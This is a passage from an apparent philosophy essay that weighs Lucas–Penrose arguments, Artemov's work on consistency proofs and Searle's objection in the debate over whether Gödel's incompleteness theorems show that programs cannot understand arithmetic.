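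The result makes it harder to claim that a formal system can establish nothing about its own consistency. Lucas's example remains, because Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the usual consistency sentence or G. Artemov also describes a trivial procedure that Peano arithmetic can verify just as well. The procedure checks whether x is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a proof, and if so, it uses the contradiction to prove whatever is required. We would learn nothing from this about whether the system is consistent, so someone has to judge which procedure expresses a genuine argument. Penrose could say that this judgement takes understanding. Artemov replies that the traditional view needs the same kind of judgement, since someone has to decide that Gödel's sentence expresses consistency.

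### Provability and understanding

Gödel's first theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind proves every truth of arithmetic. This limits what a system can prove, but leaves open whether it understands what it does prove. A student may understand why the square of an odd number is odd even if she cannot prove a much harder theorem.

Searle's objection to a program for arithmetic would also apply to a program that runs Tarski's method for Euclidean geometry, even though that method can decide every sentence in the language of Tarski's theory. Both programs handle symbols by their shapes, whether the symbols are numerals or stand for points and lines. If incompleteness showed a lack of understanding, the completeness of Tarski's theory should at least remove that reason for doubt, but it would not answer Searle's objection.

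On the ability account, being able to construct Gödel sentences and explain why they matter is part of understanding logic. The construction is mechanical, so a program can carry it out for any system whose axioms and rules it is given. Explaining why G is true if F is consistent, or noticing that Lucas's argument needs more than this conditional, would be better evidence of understanding. Gödel's theorems don't prevent a program from doing either.

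Penrose might reply that people see why G is true by knowing what it is about, while F derives "if F is consistent, then G" from the shapes of symbols alone. That may be so, but the same would be true of F's proof that 2 + 3 = 5, where incompleteness plays no part. Adding G to F's axioms would let a program prove G in one line, but would give us no new reason to think the program knew what G was about.
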